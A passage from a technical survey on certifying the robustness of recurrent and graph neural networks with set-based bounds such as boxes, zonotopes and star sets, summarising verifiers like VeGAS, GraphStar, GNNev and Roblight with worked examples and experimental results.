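These terms are at most a_r|c|, a_hi·r and u_r in absolute value. The next state therefore lies in the box with

c′ = a_c·c + u_c, r′ = a_hi·r + a_r|c| + u_r.

Setting c′ = c and r′ = r gives the steady state:

c* = u_c/(1 − a_c), r* = (a_r|c*| + u_r)/(1 − a_hi).

The rule maps this box to itself, and because a_c and a_hi are below 1, repeated steps approach it from any starting box.

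This invariant may not contain the starting state. Let a = ½ and let u lie in [0.9, 1.1]. Then c* = 2 and r* = 0.2, so the steady-state box is [1.8, 2.2], while the network starts at 0. Suppose that a prediction is correct if h > 1.45. The prediction is correct after an infinitely long sequence, but after two steps with u = 0.9 the state is only 1.35. A certificate for the infinite limit therefore doesn't guarantee correctness at any finite length. To cover every length, we can enlarge the box to [0, 2.2], which contains the starting state. One step maps this box to [0.9, 2.2], so the state never leaves it. The proof then correctly fails, because the network can reach states below 1.45.

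Xie and Alanwar extend both certificates to a repeated passage of text, in which an attacker may alter each copy differently. They chain the steps for one copy and find the steady state of the whole chain. They then use the boxes for one layer as the repeating inputs to the next. The amount of computation depends on the length of the passage but not on the number of copies.

An analysis that is exact in time can still be inexact overall. In a minGRU, a simplified gated cell from the first group, a = 1 − z and u = zg, where z is a gate. If g = 1 and z varies between 0.4 and 0.6, the true state rises from 0 towards 1 and never exceeds it. The formula gives the steady-state box [0.5, 1.5] because the analysis loses the dependency between a and u before the recurrence starts. It therefore allows both to equal 0.6, although they always add up to 1.

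### Tests on trained models

Xie and Alanwar trained two-layer models to classify film reviews and placed up to 4,096 tokens of licence text, or a repeated passage, before each review. The models trained in the ordinary way were 86–91% accurate on reviews without the added text. To measure how loose the box analysis was, they divided the margin lost in the analysis by the margin that the network could lose, as predicted from its gradient.

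On ten models with non-negative diagonal recurrences, this ratio hardly changed between 256 and 4,096 tokens of context. Chaining the steps therefore did not make the bounds worse, but they were already poor, with ratios from 508 to 178,000. When every input coordinate could change by 10⁻⁸, the certificate for infinite context succeeded on 84–93.5% of the reviews. The certificate for every number of copies succeeded on at most 0.5%, because its box must extend from the starting state to the steady state even when nothing is perturbed.

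The shape of the set made a large difference for the two complex-diagonal models. With boxes, the ratio was about 5 × 10⁶⁵ on the review alone, and nearly all bounds overflowed with 1,024 tokens of context. With disks and the same weights, the ratio stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length, and the infinite-context certificate succeeded on 89% of the reviews for one model and 93.5% for the other.

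For gated cells, the test altered a single token and measured the certified radius, the largest change that the analysis could certify. With boxes, moving the token 16 steps away from the end reduced this radius to about a ten-thousandth, and at 128 steps or more the boxes certified nothing. The box typically grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per token while the cell itself was contracting.

Xie and Alanwar had predicted that zonotopes would keep at least a tenth of the radius at 1,024 steps on 80% of the reviews. Even with 2,048 noise symbols, zonotopes did so on none of the reviews for the GRU, another common gated cell, and on 14–58.5% for the LSTMs. CROWN kept a tenth of the radius at 64 steps on all 20 reviews tried for each model, but took almost three minutes per bound. It is still an open question whether any domain with fixed-size descriptions can follow gated cells for an unlimited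 number of steps.

### Training and slow channels

Training with box bounds narrowed the ranges in earlier sections, but training on short texts can still leave them wide over long runs. For example, the channel h′ = ah + (1 − a)g, with g in [−1, 1], has a steady-state radius of 1 for every a, while its radius after n steps is 1 − aⁿ. After 512 steps, this is 0.99 if a = 0.99, but only 0.05 if a = 0.9999. Training on 512-token reviews can therefore reduce the measured uncertainty by making channels change more slowly, without shrinking their steady-state boxes.

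Mamba and minGRU have this factor 1 − a in their inputs. The real-valued S4D layer in the experiments does not. In the first training study, attackers could replace words with synonyms, and the share of reviews with a certificate was as follows:

| Model | Review alone | Infinite context | Every number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 47.6% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| minGRU type | 52.3% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
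| S4D type, real | 42.5% | 39.8% | 33.2% |

These models were only 62–68% accurate. Box training of LSTMs and GRUs failed completely, producing networks that gave every review the same label.

A second study used a gentler training schedule, which by itself let Mamba keep 78.5% of its certificates in infinite context. Xie and Alanwar then added the bound for every number of copies to the training loss and limited how slow a channel could become. The minGRU models reached 83.7% accuracy, only 0.3 points lower than with the gentler schedule alone, and had certificates for every number of copies on 72.2% of the reviews. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates but lost 9.9 points of accuracy on average, and two of its three training runs ended below the target of 78%. Training instead on the infinite-context bound, which covers only the limit, lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for minGRU and 2.2 for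 Mamba.

Limiting slow channels also limits memory. When 4,096 neutral tokens followed the review, the capped models that had certificates retained no detectable trace of it. On a separate task that required memory, only a cap set at twice the time span the task needed preserved both the certificates and most of the memory.

A stronger certificate covers every context that an attacker can build from a given set of tokens. Certification succeeded on 85.5% of the reviews for Mamba and 75.7% for minGRU when the set contained one neutral token, but on none when it contained 8 or 64 tokens.

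## A graph network with a known graph and uncertain node features

A graph network takes as input a set of nodes, each with a list of features, and the edges between them. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words each paper contains. Suppose the edges are known and only the features can vary.

A widely used form of message passing, in which every node combines its features with those of its neighbours, is the graph convolution,

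H′ = ReLU(PHW + b), with P = D^(−1/2)(A + I)D^(−1/2).

H has one row per node and one column per feature. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for every pair of nodes joined by an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I lets each node keep its own features. D is a diagonal matrix whose entry dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i, counting the node itself. The entry of P for two neighbours i and j is therefore 1/√(dᵢdⱼ). W and b come from training and are the same for all nodes.

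### Sum, mean and max

When the graph is fixed, P is constant, so PHW + b multiplies the uncertain matrix H only by constants and is affine in H. A graph convolution is then an affine layer followed by a ReLU, and all the rules from the earlier sections apply. A zonotope can store its centre and the coefficients of each noise symbol as matrices of the same shape as H, and the affine step replaces each coefficient matrix G with PGW. Back-substitution works in the opposite direction and replaces a coefficient matrix M with PᵀMWᵀ. In *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024) also compute the affine step exactly when only the node features are uncertain.

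The same holds for networks in which each node takes the plain sum or the mean of its neighbours' features. The mean divides by the number of neighbours, which is constant as long as no edges change.

The maximum is not an affine function. If one neighbour's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, the maximum is that neighbour's value. Otherwise the analysis needs a relaxation. One option is to write max(u, v) = u + ReLU(v − u) and use the ReLU rule, but then u occurs twice. For u and v in [0, 1], a zonotope gives [0, 1.5] for this formula and boxes give [0, 2]. A direct box rule, which takes the larger lower bound and the larger upper bound, gives the exact range [0, 1] but doesn't record how the result depends on u and v. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) avoids these losses with an exact verifier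 that supports sum, mean and max, but the verifier has to solve a series of constraint problems.

A proof of this kind covers one graph or a finite list of graphs. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* proves that no algorithm can verify every network that classifies whole graphs if the graphs can be arbitrarily large and their node labels are expressive enough. Recurrent networks have a similar limit when their input sequences can be any length.

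### Several routes to the same target

Suppose a feature s in [−1, 1] at a source node reaches a target node through two neighbours, and the edges into the target have weights +1 and −1. The target receives s − s = 0. With boxes, each neighbour has the range [−1, 1], so the target gets [−2, 2]. With a zonotope, s = ε and both neighbours use the same symbol, so the target gets ε − ε = 0. Boxes lose the dependency between the two neighbours, just as they lose the dependency between the branch and the skip connection in a residual block.

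An ordinary graph convolution has no negative entries in P and applies the same W at every node, but its routes can still cancel. Take four nodes in a ring, in the order source, u, target, v, with features s, 2, 0 and −2. Every node has three neighbours counting itself, so all non-zero entries of P are ⅓, and we can leave out this common factor. In the first round each node adds up its neighbours' features to get z and then computes two hidden features, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), whose sum is |z|. This gives

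z_u = s + 2, z_v = s − 2, z_target = 2 + 0 − 2 = 0.

In the second round the target adds up both hidden features over itself and its neighbours:

|s + 2| + |s − 2| + 0 = (s + 2) + (2 − s) = 4.

The output doesn't depend on s. Boxes give [1, 3] + [1, 3] = [2, 6], while a zonotope gives exactly 4 because no ReLU is unstable.

If u and v have the features ½ and −½ instead, their ReLUs become unstable. The exact range is then [1, 2], a zonotope gives [0.5, 2] and boxes give [0, 4]. The terms in s still cancel in the zonotope, and its remaining excess comes from the ReLU relaxation.

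Each further round also widens the neighbourhood that can influence the target. After K rounds it includes every node within K edges, and the verifier can ignore the rest of the graph. If each node has ten neighbours, the neighbourhood contains up to 11 nodes after one round, 101 after two and 911 after three. A zonotope needs a symbol for every uncertain feature in the neighbourhood, and the ReLUs at all of these nodes except the outermost can add more.

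### Changed words in citation networks

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the first method for proving graph convolutional networks robust to changed features. Their networks predict a paper's topic from its words and those of nearby papers in the graph, so an attacker can change the prediction for one paper by editing a nearby one.

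Each feature is binary, recording whether a word is present, so small numerical changes to it make no sense. Zügner and Günnemann instead limit the number of flips to q per node (the local budget) and Q in total (the global budget). A box around the features would let them all flip at once, so the analysis has to handle the budgets separately.

Their method first extracts the target's neighbourhood and computes a range for each hidden unit's input. It encloses every unstable ReLU in the triangle between the chord and the two lower lines. Minimising the margin between two labels under these constraints is a linear program. The method uses the dual of this program, a second optimisation problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin. Computing that bound amounts to a backward pass with an adjustable lower slope for each unstable ReLU.

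The result is a linear function of the word features, in which each possible flip lowers the bound by a known amount. To find the worst attack, the program keeps the q largest reductions at each node and then subtracts the Q largest of those from the bound. For example, suppose the bound without any flips is 1.3, and the reductions are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at one node and 0.3 and 0.2 at another. If q = 2 and Q = 3, the worst attack lowers the bound by 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2, leaving it positive at 0.1. If every word could flip, the bound would fall by 1.5 to −0.2 and the proof would fail. The analysis can treat the flips as continuous without loosening the bound, because fractional feature values between 0 and 1 would not lower it further.

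The program uses the same selection to find the ranges in the first hidden layer, and each range is the tightest possible under the budgets. But the worst flips may differ between units, and treating the ranges separately lets the attacker use the whole budget on each unit. In deeper layers the program uses boxes, which lose more precision. The experiments did not test this step, because all the networks had a single hidden layer and two rounds of message passing.

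The three datasets were citation networks with between 2,995 and 19,717 papers. An attacker could flip up to 1% of the vocabulary in each paper and 12 words in total. The table gives the share of papers with a robustness proof, and the accuracy on papers whose labels the network did not see in training:

| Dataset | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
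|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

The low shares after ordinary training mostly reflect real weaknesses in the networks. With the same budget, Zügner and Günnemann found counterexamples for about two thirds of the Citeseer papers and a quarter of those in Cora-ML. They made the flips that were worst according to the bound and ran the actual network on the altered features. For any budget, this left at most 30% of the papers undecided.

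Optimising the ReLU slopes made little difference. With a fixed lower line parallel to the chord, the largest Q that the program could certify fell by an average of 0.54 on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed. The network has only one layer of ReLUs, so relaxation errors don't pass through later ones.

Robust training added a penalty whenever the proved margin was too small. Only 10% of the papers had labels, but the penalty can also use unlabelled papers by requiring a smaller margin for the label the network currently predicts. Robust training raised the share of papers proved robust from 54% to 76% on Citeseer, but by only one percentage point on PubMed.

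Papers with a moderate number of neighbours tended to be the most robust. When a paper has few neighbours, each strongly influences the prediction, while many neighbours give an attacker more places to make changes.

Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, later replaced this relaxation with linear bounds in the input features, using boxes to find the ranges they need. They report tighter results and shorter running times than earlier methods. They also consider collective attacks. When each node is verified separately, the attacker can choose different flips to suit each one. In a collective attack, the attacker can alter the graph only once and the same flips have to work against all the targets, so fewer nodes may change their labels than the number left without a proof. Chen and colleagues account for this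 by processing the single-node results further.

### A job scheduler with more than 100 layers

Message passing can make a computation graph much deeper than those of the citation networks. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) verified Decima, a graph network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Each job is a directed graph of stages, with an edge wherever one stage depends on another's output. The network scores the stages that are ready to run, and the cluster starts the one with the highest score. Unrolling the message passing typically gives more than 100 layers, and the error of a single forward analysis can grow exponentially with depth.

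The verifier VeGAS alternates between forward and backward passes. After an ordinary forward analysis, it works back from the outputs that would violate the property to find which inner values could produce them. The next forward pass uses these narrower ranges.

The small feed-forward network with y = p + q, p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(b) shows why this helps. Linear bounds gave y ≤ 3, which is not enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. If y were greater than 2.5, both p and q would have to be greater than 0.5, since neither can exceed 2. Both ReLUs would then be active, so y = a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2. This contradiction proves the property. Splitting needed three cases to remove the relaxation error, whereas the backward pass considers only the case in which the property fails.

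In VeGAS, the backward pass solves two linear programs per neuron to tighten its range. This is slower than a plain forward pass, but VeGAS can process all neurons in a layer in parallel. If the passes do not show whether the property holds, VeGAS can run a complete search that starts from the narrower ranges.

Many scheduling properties compare one stage with several others, for instance by requiring that its score is always the highest. The same small prediction network computes each stage's score from that stage's final features, so VeGAS can enclose the final features of several stages in one set and analyse them together. If one feature lies in [−2, 2] for one stage and in [−1, 3] for another, the range [−2, 3] covers both. The combined set contains more values than either stage can have, so VeGAS refines it if the proof fails.

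One important property is strategy-proofness, which means that users cannot get their jobs scheduled earlier by misreporting them. For example, a user might misstate the average duration of a task, which changes a node feature but not the graph. Because a false report can also affect later decisions, VeGAS enumerates the possible sequences of decisions and reuses the parts of the encoding that stay the same between steps.

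Wu and colleagues proved that Decima is strategy-proof in many, but not all, of the cases they tested. They report that VeGAS was significantly faster and more precise than baselines built on existing verifiers.

### GraphStar: uncertain nodes and edges in power grids

In a power grid, the nodes are buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. A graph network can predict the voltage at each bus much faster than a conventional solver. The node features include active and reactive power, which vary with demand, and the edge features describe the impedance of the lines. Tumlin and colleagues verify such networks with GraphStar, a form of star set that they introduced in a separate 2026 paper and then built into NNV3. GraphStar uses the same formula as other star sets, X = C + Σ αᵢBᵢ with linear constraints on the αᵢ, but C and the Bᵢ are matrices with one row per node. A second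 set of the same form describes the edge features. Message passing acts on C and each Bᵢ separately and is exact. Unstable ReLUs require linear programs, as with other star sets.

The matrices Bᵢ determine which changes the proof covers. NNV's documentation page *Graph Neural Network Reachability* describes one matrix for each uncertain feature, with entries for all nodes. Taken literally, this would make the feature rise and fall at every bus together. If two loads both lie in [−1, 1], the computed difference between them would always be 0, although independent loads can differ by up to 2, so the analysis would be unsound. NNV's tutorial *Graph Neural Networks* instead lets every entry vary within its own bounds. This takes a separate coefficient for each uncertain feature at each node, or 48 for a grid with 24 buses and two uncertain features.

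Edge features can be uncertain without making message passing harder. In the architecture GINE, a node i with incoming edges from nodes j computes

zᵢ = Σⱼ (hⱼ + eⱼᵢWₑ + bₑ),

where hⱼ holds the features of node j and eⱼᵢ those of the edge. The two uncertain quantities are added, so the operation is affine in both. An uncertain edge weight in a graph convolution would instead multiply a node feature.

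According to the tutorial, NNV's GINE layer may differ slightly from the one in PyTorch Geometric, the library in which users train the models. A proof applies to the network that NNV analyses, so it holds for the trained model only if the two compute the same function.

To save time, NNV analyses only the part of the grid that can influence a given bus. With three rounds of message passing on a grid of 118 buses, this typically leaves 15 to 35 buses and cuts the number of ReLUs by a factor of three to eight. Verification then takes less than 90 seconds for perturbations of size 0.01.

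The test in NNV3 used IEEE-24, a standard model grid with 24 buses. Tumlin and colleagues compared graph convolution, GINE and SAGE, which gives a node's own features separate weights from those of its neighbours. For each architecture, they analysed ten grid states with changes to active and reactive power ranging from 0.00001 to 0.01. They checked whether each predicted voltage stayed within its safe limits. They describe the test as a demonstration of feasibility.

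In the project's wider tests on grids of 24, 39 and 118 buses, NNV proved 70–99% of the voltage properties, depending on the size of the perturbation. As the perturbations grew, the proved share typically fell less for GINE networks than for graph convolutions. This could mean that GINE is more robust or easier to analyse, because the unproved buses include both violations and undecided cases. Letting line parameters vary by 1% lowered the proved share by at most 0.2% and multiplied the running time by 1.1 to 2.9.

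NNV's developers also compared GraphStar with CORA, a tool by Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff that uses polynomial zonotopes. One task was to classify the state of the IEEE-24 power grid in a cascading-failure analysis. With perturbations of 0.005, NNV proved 99 of 100 classifications robust and CORA proved 86. Across all the tests, NNV verified up to 21.6% more graphs than CORA. Both tools handle message passing on a fixed graph exactly, so the difference probably comes from the ReLUs, where star sets can represent the full triangle relaxation.

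## A graph network whose edges may change

An attacker can also change the edges of the input graph, for example by adding a citation or deleting a link between two accounts. A robustness proof then has to cover a set of graphs on the same nodes. Liu and colleagues describe this set with a list of fragile edges and two perturbation budgets. A fragile edge is a pair of nodes whose connection the attacker may delete if it exists or add if it doesn't. Like the budgets for changed words, these budgets limit the number of changes, with a global budget Δ for the whole graph and a local budget for each node.

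If the features are known, a verifier could run the network on every permitted graph. With 20 fragile edges, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 such graphs for Δ = 2, but 616,666 for Δ = 10.

### What an uncertain edge changes

Let e be 1 if an edge is present and 0 if it is absent. A neighbour with hidden feature h then contributes e·h to the sum at the target node. After the first round, h is uncertain too, even if the input features are fixed, because it depends on edges further out. Message passing therefore multiplies two unknowns and is no longer affine. The four product bounds from the section on arbitrary graphs apply, with e between 0 and 1.

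A graph convolution also divides each message by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i, counting the node itself. In a triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3, every message has the weight ⅓. Deleting the edge between 1 and 2 lowers d₁ to 2, so the message from 1 to 3 now has the weight 1/√6 ≈ 0.41, although the edge between 1 and 3 has not changed. Adding or deleting one edge therefore alters every message that its two end nodes send or receive. A verifier also has to keep the part of the graph one step further out, because the degrees of the outermost nodes depend on the edges there.

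Each edge is either present (e = 1) or absent (e = 0), so a relaxation that lets e take any value from 0 to 1 includes graphs that cannot exist. In an undirected graph, for example, a message can cross an edge and come back, which multiplies it by e². The difference e − e² is 0 whether the edge is present or absent, but it is ¼ at e = ½.

Finally, the same edge acts in every round. Suppose the first round gives the target a hidden feature h = 2e, and the second computes o = 3e − h. Then o is 0 if the edge is absent and 1 if it is present. Boxes computed layer by layer give h the range [0, 2] and 3e the range [0, 3], so o gets [−2, 3]. The value −2 would require the edge to be present in the first round and absent in the second, so the boxes have again lost a dependency, this time between two uses of the same edge. A zonotope with e = ½ + ½ε keeps the dependency, since h = 1 + ε and o = ½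 + ½ε, which gives [0, 1]. This works only because the messages, 2 and 3, are constants. When the messages also vary, the expressions contain products of symbols, which an ordinary zonotope cannot store.

### Aggregation under a budget

Suppose a node adds up the messages 1, 2, −3, 4 and 2, which gives 6. If an attacker may delete any number of the five edges, the lowest possible sum is −3, when only the −3 remains, and the highest is 9, when only the −3 is deleted. If the attacker may delete at most two edges, the lowest sum is 0, from deleting the 4 and a 2, and the highest is still 9, so the range shrinks from [−3, 9] to [0, 9].

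*Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a rule for uncertain messages and added edges. For a lower bound, the program adds up the lower bounds of the messages from the current neighbours, then works out how much each possible edge change would lower the sum. Deleting a neighbour lowers it if the lower bound of that neighbour's message is positive, and adding a neighbour lowers it if that bound is negative. The program applies the largest reductions, as many as the budget allows. For the upper bound, it adds up the upper bounds and applies the largest increases.

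Liu and colleagues extend the rule to the maximum and the mean. The mean is harder because each switch changes both the sum and the number of neighbours, so their program compares the possible numbers of deletions and additions. For the five messages above, the ranges are:

| Aggregation | No change | Any deletions | At most two deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | [−3, 9] | [0, 9] |
| Maximum | 4 | [−3, 4] | [2, 4] |
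| Mean | 1.2 | [−3, 4] | [0, 2.67] |

Liu and colleagues prove that their bounds for the maximum and the mean are the tightest possible for a single aggregation, given the ranges of the messages. The bounds for a whole network can still be loose, because the ranges do not show where the attacker has used the budget. Even with Δ = 1, the rule allows every node to lose an edge, and a different one in each round.

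### Searching over the edges

Hojny and colleagues restore these connections with a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each fragile edge has one 0–1 variable, shared by all rounds. A constraint limits the total number of switches, and each ReLU has a 0–1 variable for whether it is active. The solver minimizes the margin between the predicted label and another label.

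The solver starts by letting all the 0–1 variables take fractional values, which leaves a linear program. If the smallest margin in this relaxation is positive, no permitted graph changes the prediction in favour of the other label. Otherwise the solver picks one variable, fixes it to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and solves the relaxation in each. It can drop a branch, with all the graphs in it, as soon as the smallest relaxed margin there is positive.

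The ranges of the hidden features determine how early this happens. When e is 0 or 1, the four product bounds allow only the correct value of e·h, but when e is fractional they allow a range of values. Suppose the solver tries e = ½ and h = 0. If the known range of h is [−10, 10], the constraints allow any product from −5 to 5. If it is [−1, 1], they allow only −½ to ½.

Static bound tightening computes the ranges once, before the search, using the budgets. Aggressive bound tightening recomputes them in every branch, using the edges the solver has already fixed. In the example with five messages and two deletions, suppose the solver has deleted the −3 and kept the 4. One deletion is left, and it can remove only a 1 or a 2 from the current sum of 9. The range is now [7, 9] instead of the static [0, 9].

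Hojny and colleagues tested both on two collections of small graphs: MUTAG, with 188 molecules, and ENZYMES, with 600 protein structures. The networks had three rounds of message passing of the SAGE type, which has no square roots of degrees. The attacker could add and delete edges, up to 1–10% of the number of edges in the graph. The local budget depended on an attack strength s: the node with the most neighbours could change s edges, a node with one neighbour fewer could change s − 1, and so on down to 0. The table gives the number of cases that the open-source solver SCIP decided within two hours each:

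| Dataset | Attack strength | Cases | No tightening | Static | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 2 | 5,915 | 5,579 | 5,831 | 5,817 |
| ENZYMES | 4 | 5,901 | 3,003 | 4,012 | 4,013 |
| MUTAG | 2 | 1,589 | 1,575 | 1,589 | 1,589 |
| MUTAG | 4 | 1,844 | 1,644 | 1,734 | 1,748 |

Static tightening cut the average time on ENZYMES at strength 2 from 606 to 231 seconds. Recomputing the ranges in every branch gave no further speedup overall, because the extra constraints also take time to process, but it did cut the average on the 44 robust MUTAG cases at strength 2 from 336 to 238 seconds. Solving a linear program for each bound of each variable gives even tighter ranges, but computing them took 6,045 seconds per case and shortened the search by only five seconds.

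The choice of solver mattered more than the tightening. The commercial solver Gurobi took 86 seconds on average for the same ENZYMES cases without tightening, and 75 with it. On MUTAG, static tightening increased Gurobi's time from 35 to 60 seconds. Nearly all of those cases have a counterexample, and a solver can find one without good bounds.

These results concern a weaker property than full robustness, since each case tests only whether one particular other label can overtake the predicted one. After finding a bug in Gurobi, Hojny and colleagues also left out every case on which the solvers disagreed. At strength 2, this removed 291 of the 1,880 MUTAG cases.

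They consider CROWN and DeepPoly difficult to use here because the layers are no longer linear once the edges are variables. The product bounds would allow linear bounds but add an error for each message on an uncertain edge.

### Polynomials in the edge variables

A single forward pass can also keep track of an edge across rounds if its sets can represent products. In their 2024 paper on graph convolutional networks, Ladner and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, in which a term may contain a product or a power of symbols. Their matrix version describes the features of all nodes at once:

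H = C + Σᵢ (α₁^(E₁ᵢ) · α₂^(E₂ᵢ) · …) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼBⱼ,

where C, the Gᵢ and the Bⱼ are matrices with one row per node, the exponents Eₖᵢ are whole numbers, and every α and β ranges over [−1, 1]. The β terms are independent errors.

Each uncertain edge gets its own symbol and the weight e = ½ + ½α. The product of two polynomials is a polynomial, so multiplying the uncertain adjacency matrix by the uncertain features is exact for these weights. The symbol keeps its identity in later rounds. For a message that crosses an edge and comes back, e² = ¼ + ½α + ¼α², so

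e − e² = ¼ − ¼α²,

with the range [0, ¼]. Boxes give [−1, 1]. The remaining excess over the true value, 0, comes from treating the edge as a weight that can be ½.

The degree d of a node is a sum of edge weights, so it is affine in the symbols, but 1/√d is not a polynomial. Ladner and colleagues enclose 1/√d the way other verifiers enclose a sigmoid, with a line or a higher-order polynomial plus an error term. For a line with slope a, the error is largest either at an end of the range of d or where the slope of 1/√d equals a.

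This error is largest for nodes with few neighbours. The chord is up to 0.038 above the curve when d lies between 1 and 2, but at most 0.0003 above it when d lies between 10 and 11. Some earlier methods avoid the square roots by dividing each message by the degree of one node only. Ladner and colleagues object that a proof about this altered network does not apply to the original one.

Keeping every product can produce a very large number of terms. The message-passing matrix P is a product of three uncertain matrices, so with k uncertain edges it can have on the order of k³ terms. Each round multiplies the features by P again, so after R rounds their number of terms can grow by a factor on the order of k³ᴿ. This is polynomial in the number of edges but exponential in the number of rounds. For ten edges and three rounds the factor is 10⁹, although there are only 1,024 graphs. The bound is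 a worst case, since a program can merge terms that contain the same product and replace terms with a looser enclosure if there are too many. In the experiments, the time needed to check all graphs one by one soon rose steeply as the number of uncertain edges grew, while the time needed with polynomial zonotopes stayed low.

The networks in these experiments had two or three rounds of message passing. On protein graphs from the Enzymes and Proteins collections, features could change by 0.001 and some edges were uncertain, but a set of fixed edges kept the graph connected. The method verified almost all the Proteins graphs and fewer of the Enzymes graphs. Ladner and colleagues suspect that the Enzymes graphs are less robust because they are smaller, and that their nodes have lower degrees d, which leads to larger errors in the enclosure of 1/√d. On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers joined by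 citations, they kept the features fixed and verified a large share of the predictions.

The method does not limit the number of switches. If ten edges are uncertain, the proof must hold for all 1,024 combinations, whereas an attacker limited to two switches (Δ = 2) can produce only 56 of them. The proof may therefore fail because of a graph that the attacker cannot build.

### GNNev: adding one round at a time

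GNNev, the exact verifier mentioned in the previous section, can treat features and edges as uncertain at the same time. Liu and colleagues first published it in August 2025.

GNNev computes budget-aware ranges for all rounds, then gives the solver only the last round and lets the earlier values be anything within their ranges. If the solver finds no counterexample even with this freedom, the network is robust. If it finds one, the counterexample may not be real, so GNNev adds the constraints of the previous round and tries again. The answer is exact once the problem includes all rounds.

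In the example with h = 2e and o = 3e − h, the constraints from the last round alone give o ≥ −2, which is enough to prove o > −2.5. To prove o ≥ 0, GNNev has to add the constraint h = 2e, so that both rounds use the same value of e. When the last round is enough, skipping the first saves a lot of computation in a large graph, because the first round involves many more nodes.

How often the solver can stop early depends on the ranges, which widen quickly with depth. Liu and colleagues measured the average width of the ranges before the ReLU in each of three rounds, with one deletion permitted. The last round has no ReLU, so its ranges are those of the scores.

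| Dataset and aggregation | Bounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | ignoring the budget | 0.67 | 9.29 | 104.66 |
| Cora, sum | using the budget | 0.58 | 7.46 | 91.94 |
| Cora, mean | ignoring the budget | 0.73 | 7.30 | 65.96 |
| Cora, mean | using the budget | 0.42 | 4.17 | 41.60 |
| Yelp, sum | ignoring the budget | 11.16 | 391.38 | 7,880.43 |
| Yelp, sum | using the budget | 1.80 | 28.76 | 711.55 |

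On Cora with sum aggregation, each further round makes the ranges about 12 times as wide, although only one edge in the whole graph can disappear. A network can amplify the effect of one deletion, so not all of this growth is error. But the ranges also include cases in which every node loses an edge of its own. On Yelp, a graph of reviews for detecting fraud, using the budget makes the ranges 11 times narrower in the last round, but they are still hundreds of units wide.

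Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with Hojny and colleagues' program on networks with three rounds and sum aggregation. Both programs used Gurobi, had five minutes per case, and checked only one other label. On Cora with up to ten deletions, GNNev decided all 2,708 cases in an average of 8.1 seconds, and the older program decided 2,706 in an average of 13.9. On CiteSeer the two were close, though the older program decided ten more cases with up to 50 deletions.

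Whole graphs are harder because the final sum includes every node, so GNNev can leave out rounds but not nodes. The results for the 600 ENZYMES graphs were:

| Deletions allowed | GNNev: proved | GNNev: counterexample | GNNev: undecided | Decided by the older program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 582 | 18 | 0 | 572 |
| 2 | 399 | 96 | 105 | 491 |
| 5 | 43 | 109 | 448 | 35 |
| 10 | 9 | 201 | 390 | 20 |
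| 50 | 2 | 542 | 56 | 20 |

The middle budgets are the hardest for GNNev. With one deletion there are few graphs to rule out, and with 50 there are so many ways to attack that the solver soon finds one. The number of undecided cases is therefore a poor measure of how robust these graphs are.

Added edges are a further difficulty because Cora has about 7.3 million ordered pairs of different papers, and nearly all of them are missing edges that an attacker might add. For the tests with additions, Liu and colleagues drew one missing edge per node at random and made only those fragile. GNNev then decided every Cora case within the time limit, but each proof covers only the sampled additions. They say the method is limited in practice because the computation required grows quickly with the number of fragile edges.

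### Roblight: cheap bounds and many branches

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, published two months after GNNev, do without a general-purpose solver. Their program, Roblight, searches over partly decided graphs, in which each fragile edge is present, absent or still unknown. At each point of the search it does the following:

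1. It gives every unknown edge its original status and runs the network on the resulting graph. If the prediction changes, this graph is a counterexample.
2. It pushes boxes through the network, allowing each unknown edge to be present or absent. If the predicted label's lower bound is at least as high as every other label's upper bound, there is no counterexample in this branch.
3. If neither test gives an answer, it picks an unknown edge and creates two branches. One switches the edge and uses up one unit of the budget, and the other keeps it as it was.

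When the budget is used up, only one graph remains in the branch, and the first test gives a definite answer for it. The search is therefore exact, even though the boxes are coarse. In the example with o = 3e − h, boxes give o the range [−2, 3], which cannot prove o ≥ 0. Once Roblight has fixed e, both rounds use the same value, and the two branches give exactly o = 0 and o = 1. Each decision restores the dependency that the boxes lost for one edge.

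Roblight gets most of its speed from fast steps and effective splits. After deciding whether an edge is present, it updates only the nodes that the edge can influence. It picks edges close to the target first, since they affect the most rounds. It also multiplies each message by the weights before adding the messages. Suppose a neighbour with the features (1, 1) has an unknown edge to the target, and the weights are 1 and −1. Adding first gives each feature the range [0, 1] and their difference the range [−1, 1], as if the edge could be present for one feature and absent for the other. Multiplying first gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the edge has no effect. The same change of order works for the mean but not for the maximum.

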